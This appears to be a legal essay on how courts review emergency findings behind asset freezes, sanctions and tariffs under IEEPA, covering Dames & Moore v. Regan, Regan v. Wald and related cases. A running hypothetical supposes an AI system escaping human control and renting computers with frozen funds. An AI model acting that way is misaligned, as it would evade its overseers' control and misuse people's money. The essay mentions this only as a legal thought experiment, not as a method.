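# Judicial Review of Emergency Findings Behind Asset Freezes, Sanctions and Tariffs

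## How emergency economic powers work and what courts can be asked to review

Emergency economic powers let a government freeze property or forbid transactions once it has made a finding, meaning an official statement of fact, that an emergency or threat exists. A freeze, also called "blocking", forbids anyone to move or deal in the property but does not change who owns it. Governments mostly use these powers against foreign states, armed groups and drug traffickers, but they could also use them in a crisis involving artificial intelligence. Suppose a government announces an AI loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The government says the system is renting computers with money held in a dozen bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and it freezes the accounts that afternoon. The owners, a small hosting company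 and two of its customers, go to court. They say the finding is false because the software is theirs, it does what they set it to do, and they can switch it off. The judge has to decide how much of the government's account the court can examine.

A standing power to freeze funds on that finding is still hypothetical. But American courts have heard challenges to freezes based on other findings since the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, so this section starts with the American statutes.

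### Where the powers come from

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president control over dealings with wartime enemies. In March 1933 Congress extended it to emergencies the president declared in peacetime, which gave Franklin Roosevelt a legal basis for closing the banks. The law did not require such emergencies to end. *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) recounts that when the Senate set up a committee on the subject in the early 1970s, Congress knew of one emergency still in force, and the committee found four. It also found more than 470 statutory provisions that gave the executive extra authority during an emergency, enough, in the committee's words, to "rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes."

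Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set a procedure for declaring, renewing and ending national emergencies. Two years after its passage, the act ended the powers that presidents still drew from the old declarations. It initially exempted the economic powers of the Trading with the Enemy Act. In 1977, Congress confined that older act to wartime and put the peacetime powers into a new law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, describe IEEPA as central to the modern American sanctions system and report doubts that its oversight provisions are strong enough for such sweeping powers.

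### From finding to freeze

To use emergency powers, the president must first formally declare an emergency. The 1976 act, printed in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018) chapter, requires the president to send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Nobody may exercise the powers until the president names the statutory provisions that the government will use.

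The 1976 act does not define "national emergency". An early House draft did, but a Senate committee removed the definition as "overly broad", and Congress left it to the individual statutes that confer the powers. IEEPA's test is in section 1701 of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", must endanger the country's economy, foreign policy or national security, and must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The president must also have declared a national emergency about it. The president may use the powers only against that threat and must make a new declaration to use them against another.

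Once the declaration is in place, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the import or export of currency and securities. The president may also freeze any property under American jurisdiction in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", which can include an American's account if a foreigner has a stake in it. The government may freeze property without a judge's approval and while an investigation is pending, so the evidence can come after the order. It may confiscate property, or take ownership of it, only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack.

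Banks have strong reasons to obey an IEEPA order. A person who willfully violates one faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, while a bank that complies in good faith is immune from suit for doing so. The owners of the hosting company would therefore have to sue the government, because a suit against their bank would be unlikely to succeed.

IEEPA covers threats from abroad, so it fits poorly with an AI system that an American company built and that runs in an American data center. The government would need a foreign source for the threat, such as copies running overseas or foreign accomplices, and a foreign interest in each account it froze. A legislature that wanted to reach purely domestic accounts would have to write a new power, and could drop both conditions. Courts would then lose two of the few conditions in IEEPA that they can check without judging how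 dangerous the threat is.

The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately after using the powers and every six months after that. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the ninety days before. One declared in 2000 over Russian uranium expired without renewal in 2013, though a newer declaration already protected the same property. Presidents can renew an emergency with little explanation. The first emergency under IEEPA, which Jimmy Carter declared on November 14, 1979, after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, is still in effect. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated November 3, extends it for a forty-eighth year on the grounds, given in one sentence, that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two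 governments are still carrying out their agreements of January 1981.

### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot override executive decisions by such votes, known as legislative vetoes, because an act of Congress with legal effect must go to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, some of whom would have to come from the party of the president who declared the emergency.

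The other rules for a vote are still law. A committee must report a resolution within fifteen calendar days, and the full house must vote within three more. The other house then has the same deadlines, so a resolution could clear Congress in about five weeks, though either house can vote to set the deadlines aside. Each house is also supposed to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should continue. Glass calculates that this should have happened more than ninety times since 1976, yet before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, and the president ended that emergency himself before a vote. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected the argument, made by a company affected by the Nicaragua sanctions, that an emergency must lapse if Congress skips its six-monthly meeting, so Congress can end an emergency only by acting.

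In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress has succeeded only once so far, in 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often tried to turn these powers into blank checks, and that Congress should limit them. But a president could veto a reform bill that cut presidential powers, just as Trump vetoed the 2019 resolution.

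Even a successful vote to end an emergency might not release the frozen money, because IEEPA allows the president to keep some property frozen afterward if claims involving the country concerned are outstanding.

### How many emergencies there are

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, keeps a running list titled *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which included 91 declarations as of June 24, 2026. The White House issued at least one more on August 26, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). According to *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026), the order authorizes the energy secretary to prohibit transactions with foreign entities that the government considers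 security risks.

Fewer of these are still in force, and the exact number is harder to determine. Glass put it at 51 in March 2025. Presidential orders have added at least five since then, while the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) mentions Ethiopia and Hong Kong among the emergencies the administration has ended. The total is probably still around fifty. The average emergency has lasted about ten years.

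Of the 87 declarations that Glass counted, all but eight imposed economic sanctions on foreign actors. So for most of the period, judges who seem relaxed about the word "emergency" were looking at a routine instrument of foreign policy. The pace and the subjects have changed recently. Between 1981 and early 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a count of Brennan Center data published in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term, and the August 2026 order brought the number to at least twelve. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, argues that almost all of the first nine were ways around Congress on matters such as energy, tariffs and immigration. She directs the Brennan Center's work on national security and is a committed critic, but the list of declarations supports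 her numbers.

### What a court can be asked

A court has to break the common complaint that "the emergency is fake" into separate questions, because it may be willing to answer only some of them. Glass distinguishes three: whether the emergency exists, whether the response crosses a constitutional line, and whether the emergency is a pretext. For economic powers, it helps to add two more, about what the statute permits and whether the measure fits the threat.

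**Does the emergency exist?** The hosting company most wants to argue that it does not. Its lawyers would read section 1701 as requiring both an unusual and extraordinary threat and a presidential declaration of an emergency about it. On that reading, declaring an emergency about an imaginary threat gives the president no powers under IEEPA. The government's lawyers would answer that Congress left the president to judge whether there is a threat. They could point to IEEPA's reporting clause, which has the president explain to Congress why he "believes" the circumstances amount to one.

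Without a definition of "national emergency", a judge has no obvious standard to apply. But the senators who removed the definition did so because it was too broad, so its removal is weak evidence that they wanted no limit at all. The Brennan Center made this point to the Supreme Court in its brief in the tariff litigation. It conceded that courts rarely review such findings and asked only that they intervene when a president exceeds even a broad range of permitted discretion. A precedent for such review is *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a dispute over rent control in Washington. The Supreme Court held that judges need not ignore an obvious mistake when a law's validity depends on an emergency, and sent the case back for evidence on whether the housing shortage had ended. Lower courts have nonetheless mostly refused to second-guess declarations under the modern statutes. Glass thinks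 they should interpret "national emergency" as they would any other statutory term.

**Does the statute allow this measure?** A court can assume that the emergency is real and decide only what the law permits, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The hosting company might win on this ground if no foreigner has any interest in its accounts. It would then get its money back without the court reviewing the government's claims about the AI.

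**Does the measure address the threat?** IEEPA's powers may be used only "to deal with" the declared threat. If the AI is supposedly paying for computers from one account, a freeze on the company's payroll account needs further explanation. Glass finds courts fairly willing to compare means and ends in this way, which requires some evidence about what the threat is.

Courts can be asked whether an emergency action violates a constitutional right. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice of the reasons and a chance to reply. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures. Courts are used to deciding such claims, but owners who win may get only a hearing, and their accounts can stay frozen until it takes place.

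**Is the stated reason the real one?** A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for an official act. Whether officials acted on a pretext is a separate question from whether the emergency exists, though people confuse the two. If officials sincerely believe a faulty report that an AI has escaped, their finding is false but not a pretext. Officials may also use a real escape as a pretext for freezing the accounts of a company they dislike. Server logs and testimony from engineers can help establish whether the AI escaped, while a case about pretext depends on what officials wrote to one another. Glass reports that judges have been reluctant to decide either question.

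### How hard a court looks

Whichever question a court reviews, it must also decide how much deference to give the government, meaning how far to accept the executive's judgment instead of forming its own.

At the weakest end of review, a court may decline to examine the finding at all, calling it a political question that belongs to the president or Congress. Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a judge decides this partly by asking whether the Constitution commits the issue to another branch or whether there is no workable legal standard for deciding it. If the existence of an AI emergency is a political question, the finding stands no matter how good the owners' evidence is.

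Under rational-basis review, the court considers the case but upholds the measure if it has a plausible, though not necessarily correct, link to a legitimate purpose. A report of strange network traffic from the company's servers would probably be enough, even if the owners had an innocent explanation.

Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the usual American test for agency decisions. The judge asks whether the agency's record and stated reasons support the decision, and does not decide whether the AI escaped. A careless or contradictory record can still lead the court to set aside the freeze, at least until the agency produces a better record. Secrecy weakens this test considerably. Section 1702(c) of IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to the judge ex parte (without showing it to the challenger), and the owners cannot explain a log entry they have never seen. By its terms,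 the clause creates no right to judicial review. It covers determinations made under section 1702, which contains the freezing powers, whereas the finding of a threat is made under section 1701.

In full review, the court decides the question for itself. Judges routinely do this with questions of law, such as what "regulate" means in a statute. In a full review of the facts, the judge would hear witnesses and cross-examination, then decide independently whether anyone could still switch the system off. The owners need this kind of review, but it is the hardest kind to get in this field.

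Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, proposes a sliding scale for trade and investment cases. Courts should defer heavily when the government is trying to stop an adversary from gaining strength, because officials may hold secret information and the president is acting close to his role as commander-in-chief. They should defer much less when the government is trying to fix a domestic weakness, because the evidence is mostly public and security is more likely to be a pretext for economic policy. An escaped AI is hard to place on this scale. The government would describe it as an adversary, but much of the best evidence about the system might be on the owners' machines. If deference depends on who knows more, the government's claim to it would be weaker than in a case about, say, Iranian procurement networks.

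### Why the president escapes ordinary agency review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 provides for arbitrary-and-capricious review of most federal decisions, but it does not cover the president. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department had assigned military personnel stationed overseas to their home states, which moved a seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. A trial court found the decision arbitrary and capricious, but the Supreme Court reversed. The commerce secretary had taken no final action for a court to review, because the secretary's figures had no legal effect until the president sent them to Congress. The president's action was final, but the president is not an "agency" under the act. Out of respect for the separation of powers, the justices would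 not read the act to cover the president unless Congress expressly included him.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) further limited challenges to presidential decisions. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which the president had approved on the recommendation of an expert commission. They alleged that officials had broken the procedures in the base-closure statute. Because *Franklin* ruled out a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the lower court had treated the alleged breach of the statute as a breach of the Constitution. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a president who exceeds a statute has not necessarily violated the Constitution. It also held that where a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts may not review how he used that discretion.

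Kovacs, in *Constraining the Statutory President*, objects that the president can exercise a power that comes entirely from a statute without giving notice, taking comments, explaining the decision or defending it in court. An agency that makes a binding decision must ordinarily do all of these.

Agency decisions are also exempt from review under the act where another statute rules out review or where the law commits the decision to the agency's discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the second exception in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), brought by a fired CIA employee. The law let the director dismiss employees whenever he should "deem" it advisable. The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing his decision, though the employee could still bring constitutional claims. Similar wording could limit review of an AI freeze power. If the power applies when an AI "has escaped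 human control," a judge can examine whether it has, but may not be able to if the power applies when an official "deems" it to have escaped.

The hosting company would still have constitutional claims, and it could sue the officials who carry out the order on the ground that they have no legal power to do so. It may have a better chance challenging the Treasury Department's decision to freeze its accounts. The president usually declares the emergency, and the Treasury decides whose property to freeze, a step called designation. Because the Treasury is an agency, a court can review whether its record supports the conclusion that these particular accounts are part of the threat. If the president's own order listed the account numbers, the owners would lose most of their ability to seek that review.

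## Dames & Moore v. Regan: the Iranian assets case of 1981

The Supreme Court first interpreted IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, which arose from the first emergency under the statute. An American engineering firm wanted to collect a claim against Iran from Iranian property that the US government had frozen, but the government had promised to return Iran's money as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The firm lost, and government lawyers have since cited the decision to support broad presidential powers. But the firm never argued that the emergency was false, so the case offers limited guidance to someone whose account the government has frozen on a false finding.

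### The freeze and the rush of creditors

On November 4, 1979, several hundred demonstrators overran the American embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. They held 52 of them for 444 days. A Department of Justice history of the legal side of the crisis, published in October 1984, describes how quickly the government froze Iranian assets. At 4:45 a.m. on November 14, a Treasury watch officer read a French wire report that Iran was about to withdraw its money from American banks. The treasury secretary woke President Carter an hour later, and at 8:00 Carter signed the freeze order, which government lawyers had been drafting for several days.

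The order covered property of the Iranian government and its central bank, including dollar deposits in the foreign branches of American banks. It did not cover property that belonged entirely to private Iranians. The Justice Department puts the frozen assets at nearly $6 billion, although the two governments later bargained over considerably more.

American banks with unpaid loans and companies with unpaid contracts wanted a share of this money. On November 23 the Treasury allowed them to sue Iran and obtain prejudgment attachments, which are court orders that tie up a defendant's property so that it is still there if the plaintiff wins. They could not obtain final judgments, and the Treasury could revoke its permission at any time. Creditors eventually filed about 400 suits.

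Dames & Moore, a Los Angeles firm, sued in December 1979 for about $3.4 million that it said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it under a contract. A federal court issued attachments against the property of several Iranian banks. In February 1981 the firm won a judgment against Iran and the agency, but the U.S. government later said the judgment violated the freeze. The firm then tried to collect from Iranian property in Washington State, but the United States and Iran had already made a deal.

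### The Algiers Accords

American and Iranian officials never met face to face in the final negotiations; Algerians carried the proposals between them. In December 1980 Iran demanded $24 billion, and in early January it lowered its demand to $9.5 billion in frozen assets. The Americans replied that they could not deliver even that much at once. Creditors had attached the deposits in commercial banks in the United States, and the banks would probably go to court before handing them over. The two sides settled on an immediate transfer of $7.955 billion.

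Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher initialed the agreements, known as the Algiers Accords, at 3:00 a.m. on January 19, 1981. Iran released the hostages the next day, half an hour after Ronald Reagan became president. Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion paid off loans from groups of banks, $1.418 billion stayed in escrow for other bank debts, and about $2.9 billion was left for Iran.

The United States also promised to end the lawsuits against Iran and to return, by July 19, 1981, the Iranian money still in American banks. American claimants would take their cases to a new nine-member tribunal in The Hague. The tribunal would pay its awards from an account that opened with $1 billion of Iran's money, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

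Carter signed ten executive orders to carry out the accords, cancelling the attachments and directing anyone holding Iranian government property to transfer it. On February 24 Reagan ratified the accords and suspended the creditors' claims, which would have "no legal effect" in American courts unless the tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction over them. Dames & Moore lost its attachments and could not enforce its judgment or go on suing the banks. It also doubted that the tribunal would hear its claim, because the accords excluded some contracts that sent disputes to Iranian courts, and its own contract had such a clause.

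The firm sued the government and Treasury Secretary Donald Regan on April 28, 1981, and a district court dismissed the case. In other creditors' cases, two federal appeals courts upheld the president's actions, while a trial judge in New York, Kevin Duffy, ruled against them on June 11. That same day, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Dames & Moore's case without waiting for an appeals court to rule. The justices heard argument on June 24 and decided the case on July 2, 65 days after the firm sued.

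Courts rarely work this fast, but the government needed a quick ruling because it had to return the money by July 19. It had even searched the federal courts for a claimant willing to petition the Supreme Court. In disputes with owners of frozen accounts, the government is usually content to wait.

### Two actions with different legal grounds

The Court upheld both the cancellation of the attachments and the suspension of the claims, but on different grounds.

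In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized the president to cancel the attachments and order the transfer of the assets. Dames & Moore's lawyer, C. Stephen Howard, had told the justices at oral argument that IEEPA let the president freeze and unfreeze property but not send it abroad. The older Trading with the Enemy Act let the president take title to enemy property and protected American creditors when he did, but Congress left the power to take title out of IEEPA. Howard found it inconceivable that the lesser power to freeze would let a president move the property beyond the creditors' reach.

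He also warned against reading IEEPA's long list of verbs and nouns literally. On that reading, he said, if a Canadian neighbor had lent him money secured on his house, the president could respond to an emergency with Iran by making him deed the house to the Ayatollah. The justices were not persuaded. They found that the statute's words covered what the president had done, and that an action Congress had expressly authorized deserved the strongest presumption in its favor. They also found that the government did not owe the firm compensation for the attachments, because the firm had obtained them under a license that the Treasury could revoke. Justice Lewis Powell dissented on compensation and would have let the Court of Claims decide it case by case.

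The Court held that IEEPA did not authorize the president to suspend an American company's right to sue Iran, which is hard to describe as property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Court also found no authorization in the Hostage Act of 1868, which tells presidents to use means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has unjustly imprisoned.

The Court upheld the suspension of claims even though neither IEEPA nor the Hostage Act authorized it. The justices read both laws as signs of "congressional acceptance of a broad scope for executive action". Presidents had also long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement, without a treaty, and Congress had passed laws that accommodated the practice. The justices treated this history as acquiescence, meaning that Congress had consented by going along with a practice it knew about. They did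 not decide whether the suspension had taken the firm's property, after the government conceded that the Court of Claims could hear that question later.

Howard argued that the earlier settlements were different because the government had used diplomacy to help citizens who couldn't practically sue a foreign state. Congress had given them a practical way to sue in 1976, he said, and now the president was sacrificing their lawsuits to reach a diplomatic goal.

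### Jackson's three categories

The Court's approach came from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman said that a strike would endanger the war effort, but the Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion, reprinted in part by Open Casebook, that sorted presidential actions by their relation to the will of Congress:

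- When Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action, the president's authority is "at its maximum", because he has his own powers and all that Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president must rely on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the two branches may share authority or its distribution is uncertain.
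- When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

The cancelled attachments belonged in Jackson's first category. The suspended claims were harder to place, and the government's lawyer, Rex Lee, told the justices that the claims fell in either the first or the second. Justice William Rehnquist, who had once been Jackson's law clerk, wrote in the Court's opinion that presidential actions fall along a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition rather than neatly into three categories.

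The spectrum helps a president when no statute quite covers what he wants to do, because related laws and years of congressional inaction can move his measure toward the authorized end. Justice Felix Frankfurter had offered a similar idea in *Youngstown*. *Implied Presidential and Congressional Powers* explains that he thought a long executive practice, combined with acquiescence by Congress, could inform the meaning of the Constitution's "executive power". Marks and Grabow subtitled their article *The President's Foreign Economic Powers After Dames & Moore v. Regan* "Legislation by Acquiescence".

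Congress's silence was doubtful evidence of consent in 1981, and it is weaker evidence now. Eric Lieberman, the lawyer for Iran's central bank, told the Supreme Court that Congress could have overridden the president by concurrent resolution. Three committees had held hearings on the accords, and Congress had passed no such resolution. But Justice Department lawyers had concluded in November 1979 that such overrides were unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court later agreed in *Chadha*. Since that decision, Congress's failure to stop a president may mean only that it lacks the votes to overcome a veto.

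### An emergency that nobody disputed

Lieberman began by pointing out that no litigant or lower court had challenged the existence of the emergency. Howard had already conceded that the freeze itself was valid. Iran was openly holding American diplomats when Carter declared the emergency, so a challenge to the finding would have failed.

The justices therefore had no reason to decide whether a court may review a finding of emergency, and they had no evidence on the subject. The government had not contested the firm's account of the facts and had asked the trial court to dismiss the case on the law alone.

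Lieberman suggested that the president's implementation of the accords had become a political question because Congress had reviewed it and seen no problem. The Court still decided whether the president's actions were legal. Although *Dames & Moore* is not a precedent for accepting a false finding, it is evidence that judges will interpret IEEPA while an emergency is in force, even when the government says that a foreign agreement depends on the result.

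One of Lee's arguments makes the emergency finding more important. He acknowledged that IEEPA's language was very broad, but pointed out that the president could use the statute only in a national emergency. If that condition is supposed to make the broad language safe, a court that refuses to examine whether it is met removes much of the protection.

### How far the precedent reaches

Later readers have often read the case as endorsing wide presidential discretion. An early law review note, also titled *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, was subtitled "Supreme Court acquiescence to broad presidential discretion". In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the government argued that the president's power to settle claims also let him order state courts to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court refused to extend the claims-settlement cases that far. The government cited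 *Dames & Moore* again to defend the tariffs Donald Trump imposed under IEEPA in 2025.

The 1981 opinion warns several times against such uses. The justices wrote that they were trying to rest the decision on the narrowest possible ground and would "lay down no general 'guidelines'" for other situations. They described the Court's earlier decisions in this area as "rare, episodic", and of little value as precedents. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices quoted these warnings against the government and called the 1981 decision "exceedingly narrow". They also used the decision against the president's position, because the Court had read IEEPA closely enough in 1981 to find that it did not authorize the suspension of claims.

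That description weakens the case as support for deference in general, but it leaves the 1981 holding on frozen assets and its reasoning intact, which matters more to anyone who wants a court to release money quickly.

### Frozen money as a bargaining chip

The Court reasoned that Congress authorizes freezes partly so that the president can use foreign assets as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations, since the other government may make concessions to get them back. If creditors across the country could attach the assets, they could reduce or exhaust them, leaving the president with less to offer. The justices therefore rejected a reading of IEEPA that would have let private attachments survive the president's order.

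Some evidence supported this concern. The attachments had limited what American negotiators could deliver in January 1981, although they may also have helped persuade Iran to lower its demands.

In the summer of 1980 the government asked trial judges to pause hundreds of creditors' suits, warning in affidavits that a judgment could send Iran an unintended signal or endanger the talks. According to the Department of Justice, a federal court in California paused 20 cases after reading classified affidavits from the secretary of state and his deputy, while Judge Duffy refused to pause 96 cases in New York. After the accords, Secretary of State Alexander Haig warned that if courts kept the assets tied up, "the whole structure of the agreements may begin to crumble".

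A judge who hears such warnings has reason to avoid releasing property early, because frozen property can still be returned if the government later loses, though its owner may have gone out of business by then. If the judge releases the property and the government later wins, the money may be out of reach and the negotiation may have failed. The judge also has few independent ways to check a prediction about how a foreign government will react.

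The reasoning would apply only partly to an AI freeze power. The hosting company in the earlier example says the frozen money is its own, and there may be nobody to bargain with. The government would probably argue instead that an escaped AI could spend the money on more computers before an appeal court could act. This would give a judge a similar reason to wait, but only if an AI had escaped. The owners' whole case is that none has, whereas in 1981 both sides agreed about the facts of the emergency.

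## Regan v. Wald and later refusals to review emergency declarations

Nobody disputed the emergency in *Dames & Moore* (1981). In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), Americans who wanted to visit Cuba argued that no emergency justified stopping them. They lost 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court, but the justices did not have to decide whether a court may reject a president's emergency finding. Lower courts have faced that question more directly in cases about Japanese zippers, laser mirrors, Nicaraguan coffee and the wall on the Mexican border, but none of them ruled on whether the emergency was real.

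### How the Cuba embargo outlived its emergency

The Treasury issued the Cuba embargo regulations in 1963 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which then still gave presidents emergency powers in peacetime. The regulations prohibited any transaction involving property in which Cuba or a Cuban had an interest. That covered hotel bills and taxi fares in Havana, so most Americans could not go there. In March 1977 the Treasury relaxed the rule by letting visitors pay ordinary travel expenses under a general license, a standing permission that requires no application. The Treasury could revoke the license at any time.

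Later that year Congress moved the peacetime powers into IEEPA and had to decide what to do about the embargoes already in force. Few of them rested on anything members of Congress recognized as an emergency. At a House hearing, Representative Jonathan Bingham asked Julius Katz, a State Department official, which emergency justified the government's use of the old act. Katz cited the threat of communist aggression, which President Truman had declared an emergency in 1950, during the Korean War. "Are you serious?" Bingham asked. A Treasury lawyer testified that the administration would find it hard to declare a new emergency over Cuba in good faith.

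Congress did not want to give up the embargoes without getting something in return, or to make the president declare emergencies that did not exist. It therefore added a grandfather clause that let the president go on exercising the "authorities" he was exercising toward a country on July 1, 1977, if he determined each year that this was in the national interest. That test is much easier to meet than IEEPA's requirement of an unusual and extraordinary threat.

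In 1982 the Reagan administration narrowed the license for travel to Cuba to reduce the country's hard-currency earnings. Journalists, officials, researchers and people with close relatives in Cuba could still go, but tourists and ordinary business travelers could not. The administration declared no new emergency and agreed that it had not followed IEEPA's procedures. Several individuals and two organizations concerned with Cuba sued in June 1982, according to *Reagan v. Wald*, a case history by the Center for Constitutional Rights, one of the groups behind the lawsuit. A federal appeals court ruled for the challengers in 1983, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while it considered the case.

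The parties disputed the meaning of the word "authorities" in the statute. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, reasoned that the travel license was itself an exercise of the president's authority over Cuban property. The authority to forbid travel spending had therefore survived, even though the president was allowing most of it in July 1977. If Congress had meant to preserve only the restrictions then in place, he wrote, it could easily have said so.

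Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, answered that Congress had preserved only what presidents had already done. An early draft had contained a second clause that expressly preserved unused powers. Bingham objected to the clause and the subcommittee removed it, although the Court's majority thought members might have found it unnecessary. Blackmun also pointed to China, where a general license had permitted most trade since 1971 although the old prohibition had not been repealed. On the majority's reasoning, a president could have restored the entire embargo by canceling the license, without finding any new emergency. The government replied only that the question had become moot in 1980, when the president gave up the old powers over China.

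An emergency declared decades earlier thus supported a new prohibition in 1982, and the only recent determination behind it was that the embargo served the national interest. A power to freeze accounts when an AI escapes control could expand in the same way. The government might freeze several accounts after an escape, then release most of them by license once engineers had shut the system down. If the license counted as a continuing use of the power, officials could cancel it years later and freeze the accounts again without showing that any AI was out of control. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a current finding for every new or restored restriction.

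### The travelers' claim that the emergency was over

The travelers also argued that the restrictions violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects a liberty to travel. The main obstacle was *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which the Supreme Court had let the State Department refuse to validate passports for Cuba. The Court had noted that the plaintiff sued less than two months after the missile crisis of October 1962. The travelers' lawyers said that by 1982 there was no comparable emergency, only the "normal" tensions of international affairs.

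Rehnquist replied that *Zemel* had not depended on the justices' own analysis of foreign policy. He quoted a 1952 decision that described foreign relations as "largely immune from judicial inquiry or interference". But he also cited sworn statements by State Department officials, who said that Cuba supported armed violence in the Western Hemisphere and kept close to 40,000 troops in Africa and the Middle East. He found that these statements provided an "adequate basis" for restricting the flow of money to Cuba. The Court thus wanted some account from officials to rely on, but accepted the one it received without testing it.

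Government lawyers can quote this passage in any case about a foreign threat, but it has limited value as a precedent on emergency findings. The grandfather clause did not require a current emergency, so the Court had no statutory finding to review. The travelers argued that the restriction was unconstitutional because there was no emergency, but the dissenters did not reach that argument because they would have ruled for the travelers on the statute. An owner whose account the government freezes under IEEPA has a stronger basis for seeking review, because IEEPA grants the power only when there is a threat.

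### Zippers and laser mirrors

In August 1971 Richard Nixon declared an emergency over the U.S. balance-of-payments deficit and put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports. Yoshida International challenged the surcharge on three shipments of Japanese zippers, arguing that no statute gave the president the power to impose it. The Customs Court agreed in 1974, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in November 1975, almost four years after Nixon ended the surcharge.

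Chief Judge Markey (1975) wrote in *United States v. Yoshida International, Inc.* that courts would not normally review the "essentially political questions" of whether to declare or continue an emergency, but would review what the president did in response. Later courts have often repeated this distinction. Markey added in a footnote that courts would not examine whether a president had declared an emergency in good faith, and that "judicial suspicion" was no basis for a decision. He noted that Congress had amended the Trading with the Enemy Act twice since 1933 without defining an emergency or setting conditions for declaring one.

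Markey then tested the surcharge itself, which had to be reasonably related to both the power Congress had delegated and the particular emergency. He found that it was, because it was temporary, stayed within the ceilings in the existing tariff schedule and targeted the trade deficit that had prompted the declaration. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs under IEEPA, whose wording closely follows the older act. That ruling concerned the tariffs themselves, so it left Markey's distinction between an emergency and the response to it in place.

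Owners can sometimes win under that distinction. Markey cited *Real v. Simon* (1975) as a case in which a measure went too far. Another appeals court held there that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by blocking a securities account in which a deceased Cuban was said to have an interest. It could do so without deciding whether Cuba was a threat.

The same approach does little to guard against a false finding, because a measure can be well suited to a threat that doesn't exist. Freezing the hosting company's account, for example, would be a reasonable response if an AI really were renting computers with the company's money. Markey acknowledged that the power might be dangerous in the hands of an "unscrupulous, rampant President" who declared an emergency when none existed, but he thought only Congress could deal with that risk.

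Nixon ended the surcharge in December 1971 but left the emergency in force. On September 30, 1976, when the statute authorizing American export controls was about to expire, Gerald Ford continued the controls under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Instead of declaring a new emergency, he relied on Truman's from 1950 and Nixon's from 1971. A week later the Commerce Department refused to license a sale of laser mirrors to the Soviet Union by Spawr Optical, a California company owned by Walter and Frances Spawr. The company shipped the mirrors through Switzerland in February 1977 anyway, and a jury convicted the couple and the firm.

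The Spawrs argued on appeal that there was no genuine emergency when they made the shipment, and that the controls had no rational relation to any emergency then in force. Judge Choy (1982), in *United States of America v. Spawr Optical Research, Inc.*, saw no compelling reason to address the first argument. The old act set no standard for judging whether an emergency existed, and it let the president define its terms, including "national emergency", as long as his definitions were consistent with the act's purposes.

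On the second argument, Choy assumed for the sake of argument that the controls had to be rationally related to the emergency. He found that they were, because Truman's proclamation referred to preventing aggression and armed conflict, and limiting exports of strategic goods served that aim. Almost any Cold War trade restriction would have served a purpose that broad. The court upheld the convictions. Walter Spawr's sentence was five years' probation, with the first six months in a "jail-type institution".

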